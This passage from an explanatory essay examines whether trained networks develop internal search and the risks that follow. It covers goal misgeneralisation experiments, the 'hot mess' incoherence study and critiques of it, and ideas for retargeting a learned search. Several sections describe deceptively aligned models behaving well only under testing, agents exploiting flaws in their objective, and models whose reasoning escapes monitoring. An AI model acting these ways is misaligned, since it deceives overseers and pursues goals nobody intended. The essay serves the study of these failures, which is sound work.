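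Search supplies none of these conditions. A* can find a route anywhere on a map without representing its own future or the people who maintain it. Search matters most to the argument because deceptive alignment is a plan, in which an agent does one thing now to achieve another later. An agent that compares the consequences of plans could therefore arrive at it even if training had never rewarded anything like it. A network could also learn to behave better when it detects a test without planning anything, so a difference between test and ordinary behaviour would not prove deceptive alignment.

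In the AI Impacts interview, Shah said that if misaligned AI led to human extinction, deception would almost certainly be involved. Shah would also be surprised if earlier, less harmful deception had not already revealed the problem. But people would have to recognise that deception, and one way to do so, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

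### Competence that outlasts the intended goal

The main reason to worry about search is that it can keep working in situations that training never covered. If the tic-tac-toe board is enlarged to four squares by four, the table of stored moves becomes useless, but minimax needs only the new rules. If someone had also swapped its scores for a win and a loss, minimax would use the same skill to try to lose. An error in the goal of a general search affects every situation the search can handle, while an error in a stored rule affects only the situations where that rule applies.

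Search can also find actions that nobody foresaw. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose inner objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to collect dust is to clean the floor. But if cleaning the floor yields 100 grams and the soil in a potted plant yields 2,000, a robot that predicts the result of each available action and picks the one with the highest predicted yield will empty the pot. A robot that only follows cleaning habits would not do this, because none of its habits involve the plant.

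The amount of search matters too. If one plan in 10,000 scores well by exploiting a flaw in the objective, a search that samples ten plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of including such a plan, while one that samples 100,000 is almost certain to. But real planners don't sample at random, and a planner that considers only ten plans, all suggested by habits learned in training, would probably never consider one that exploits the flaw. The danger depends on how the planner generates options as well as on whether it compares them.

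### Goals that can't be separated out

Many classic arguments about AI risk assume a powerful intelligence that can be given any goal, so that giving it the wrong one leads to catastrophe. The mishmash of heuristics that Shah expected doesn't match that assumption, because no separate part of it contains the goal.

When the interviewers asked why that would be safer, Shah replied that it might not be, but that it was a reason to be less confident in the original arguments. The point supports little more than that. People don't divide neatly into a goal and an intelligence either, yet they have driven many other species to extinction, mostly without intending to. But a mixture of heuristics makes a system less likely to pursue one objective to an extreme, because different heuristics take over in different situations.

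In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov suggests that a network trained end to end may be safer than one that writes computer code to solve a problem. Such code would tend to use explicit search with simple objectives, as human programmers prefer to, and Vendrov thinks much of the danger lies in these simple, brittle objectives. On this view, the short, readable programs that people tend to trust could behave less predictably in new situations than a large network nobody understands.

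Vendrov labels this speculative and admits in a footnote that sufficiently capable systems without search could be just as lethal. Vendrov claims only that, of two equally capable systems, the one that searches is more likely to fail catastrophically in a new situation. No experiment has tested this directly, and a test would be hard to run because it requires two systems with the same abilities but different algorithms.

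### Wrong goals with no search shown

Agents can pursue the wrong goal competently even when nobody has found a search process inside them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right, usually ignoring the coin.

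Another of their experiments resembles the red-door maze. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then placed it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. In a third game, keys opened chests and only the chests gave a reward. The agent trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

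These agents choose each action in one pass through a network with no memory, and Langosco and colleagues identified their goals from behaviour. Their definition depends on whether a goal explains an agent's actions better than a fixed rule does. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) state that a model doesn't need an internal representation of a goal. By their definition, a model has misgeneralised if it could easily learn to do the intended task in the new situation but instead competently does a different one.

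One of their examples has no obvious use for search. They gave Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. In each sample, the model had to ask the user for two unknown values before answering. When they asked for 6 + 2, Gopher often asked "What's 6?". This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, but it also fits a simple habit of asking, so describing a model as having a goal can imply little about how it works inside.

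In another example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing reward. Acting at random would have scored around zero, so the agent's competence made the result worse. Agents that may not search at all can therefore already pursue the wrong goal skilfully, on a small scale, which is the danger that search is supposed to create.

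None of these experiments rules out search, because the researchers didn't look for it. The maze agents might contain something like the path-growing mechanism in the Sokoban network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of them in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, but they were looking for goals, not search. The agent had learned to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

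The researchers could predict whether the agent would go to the cheese from three distances in the maze with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the agent more, even when the walking distance was the same. So this network has at least two goals, and the situation determines which one it pursues. This is evidence against a single stable objective, at least in a small network of 3.5 million weights.

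Safety testing also relies on behaviour. Mini and colleagues note that researchers traditionally try to predict what a model will do by testing it on a range of inputs. Such tests can expose misbehaviour without showing whether it came from search, heuristics or imitating people. Knowing the algorithm matters more for predicting what a model that passes the tests will do later.

### Systematic or erratic failures

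A system that pursues a stable but wrong objective should fail in a consistent direction. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, questioned in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) whether smarter systems would be that consistent, since people are highly intelligent and often undermine their own aims. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme on which Sohl-Dickstein also worked, tested the idea by asking models the same questions at least 30 times. They split each model's errors into two parts:

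error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The model's incoherence is its variance divided by its total error. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose errors cancel out on average.

For coding tasks, they scored each software test as passed or failed. On a single test, the measure works out like this:

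| Attempts that pass | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |

Researchers tested models from mid-2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science questions, coding and safety questionnaires. Incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

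On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors. On the hardest questions, errors became slightly less consistent with size, but this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They also conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals, which a model could pursue consistently because training rewards them.

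### Training a network to imitate an optimiser

One of their experiments tests directly how reliably a network can optimise. Hägele and colleagues wrote an ordinary optimisation program that walks downhill to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

The lowest point is b, and the matrix A sets how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. The bowl curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes it awkward to descend. Transformers of different sizes were trained to read a position, written out in digits, and predict the program's next step. In the test, each transformer had to continue from its own previous steps.

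Every model's errors became more incoherent as it took more steps. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was random. The researchers concluded that the models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This is weaker evidence about inner optimisers than it seems. Every training example showed the correct step towards the correct target, so there was no equivalent of the red object for a model to learn to pursue instead. The transformer also has to output only one step at a time, which it could do without comparing options. The experiment does show that small errors can build up when a network imitates a long process, which is an obstacle to carrying out a long plan.

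### Objections to the hot mess result

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the small transformers' bias came from a lack of ability rather than from pursuing a different goal, so their improvement with size is almost no evidence about misaligned goals in much more capable systems. RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence", because under the paper's definition a rock is perfectly coherent and a model that almost never makes mistakes can be extremely incoherent.

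The table of pass rates supports this. On a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from 50% to 90% becomes more "incoherent" just by failing less often. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why long attempts were more incoherent, because they were about as accurate as short ones.

That result has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the available answers than a short one can, so the pattern could come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) proposes testing a model by repeating important information just before it decides. Errors that then disappear were probably lapses of memory, while those that remain might reflect a problem with the model's values.

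One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead.

A more basic limitation is that the study measures errors on tasks with known right answers. An agent that seeks red things makes no errors in a maze where every door is red, so its wrong objective adds nothing to bias or variance. The same is true of a deceptively aligned model during testing. The results are useful evidence about how models fail on tasks that are hard for them, but they can't show whether a successful model has the intended goal.

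Incoherence may also do little to make a system safer. A commenter on RobertM's post remarked that a nematode may be more coherent than a human, but that orcas would be much safer around the nematode. Another reader, commenting on Sohl-Dickstein's essay, similarly argued that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence.

### Narrower tasks

If training on varied tasks encourages search, developers could try to prevent it by training many narrow systems instead, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested. This would also limit the effects of a wrong goal, because a system that can only play chess couldn't pursue that goal in other areas. But people would lose the general models they now use for a wide range of tasks.

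However, narrow training can make wrong goals more likely. The CoinRun agent ignored the coin because the coin had always been in the same place during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where agents collect apples and use shields to protect themselves from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, while one trained on 100-step games, which included time without monsters, switched to apples.

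Variety can therefore strengthen one step of the argument, by favouring search, and weaken another, by helping training distinguish the intended goal from its substitutes. The two effects need different kinds of variety. CoinRun's levels varied widely in layout, which taught the agent to get past obstacles but not what to aim for. A developer worried about inner objectives would do better to vary whatever separates the intended goal from likely substitutes than to reduce variety overall.

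### Building the search in openly

Developers could instead write the search in ordinary code and train a network only to score outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that developers would then be training the network directly to predict reward. Developers could also inspect the scores to see which plan the search ranked highest.

The scoring network could still be wrong in new situations. If it had seen only red doors, it might predict a reward for any red object, and the search would then find effective ways to reach red objects. Vendrov's worry about explicit search and simple objectives applies fully here. Building in a search also doesn't guarantee that the network won't learn its own, since Leela's network learned to look ahead by imitating the results of a hand-written tree search. Built-in search is easier to examine than hidden search, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing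 the goal.

### Changing the goal of a learned search

If training does produce a general search, the same property that makes it dangerous might make it correctable. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes three steps:

1. Find the network's internal representation of what its developers want, such as "what the user intends".
2. Find the search process and the place where it takes in its goal.
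3. Connect the two, so that the search pursues the developers' target.

Wentworth argues that if people set the search's objective themselves, the problem of an unintended inner objective would disappear completely. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong choice could be disastrous. The method also works only if the network has a usable concept of the target. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that the relevant concepts may exist but be too fuzzy to aim a search at.

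Commenters mostly attacked the assumption that one search could serve a new goal equally well. One pointed to the chess engine Stockfish, whose stored knowledge is all about winning. If its goal became owning as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames would be useless and it would have to learn new rules for judging positions. Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. Each is probably right about some systems, and a network trained for a single purpose seems more likely to resemble Stockfish.

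A planner may also set itself many smaller goals, and replacing all of them would break it. Wentworth would therefore change only the goal of the outermost search and let that search set its own subgoals. Researchers would first have to identify the outermost search, which nobody has done in a large model.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at one point in the maze network track where the cheese is. Setting just one of that layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value, in one of these channels, often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and editing all 11 channels helped only slightly. Moving the cheese itself was more effective than any edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

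This falls well short of Wentworth's proposal. The edit makes the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else, but it doesn't replace the goal of reaching cheese or remove the network's tendency to head for the corner. The Sokoban network would be even harder to retarget, because its goal of joining boxes to targets is spread through the weights that build its paths. A prompt can easily give a reasoning model a new goal, but it doesn't remove any objective that the weights might also contain.

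Wentworth adds that trained systems may not be very dangerous if they turn out to have no retargetable search. The agents that ran past the coin or followed the wrong leader are a reason to doubt this, because they competently pursued the wrong goals and no one has found such a search in them. But they were small agents in simple games, so they can't show how much harm a far more capable system could do without general-purpose search.
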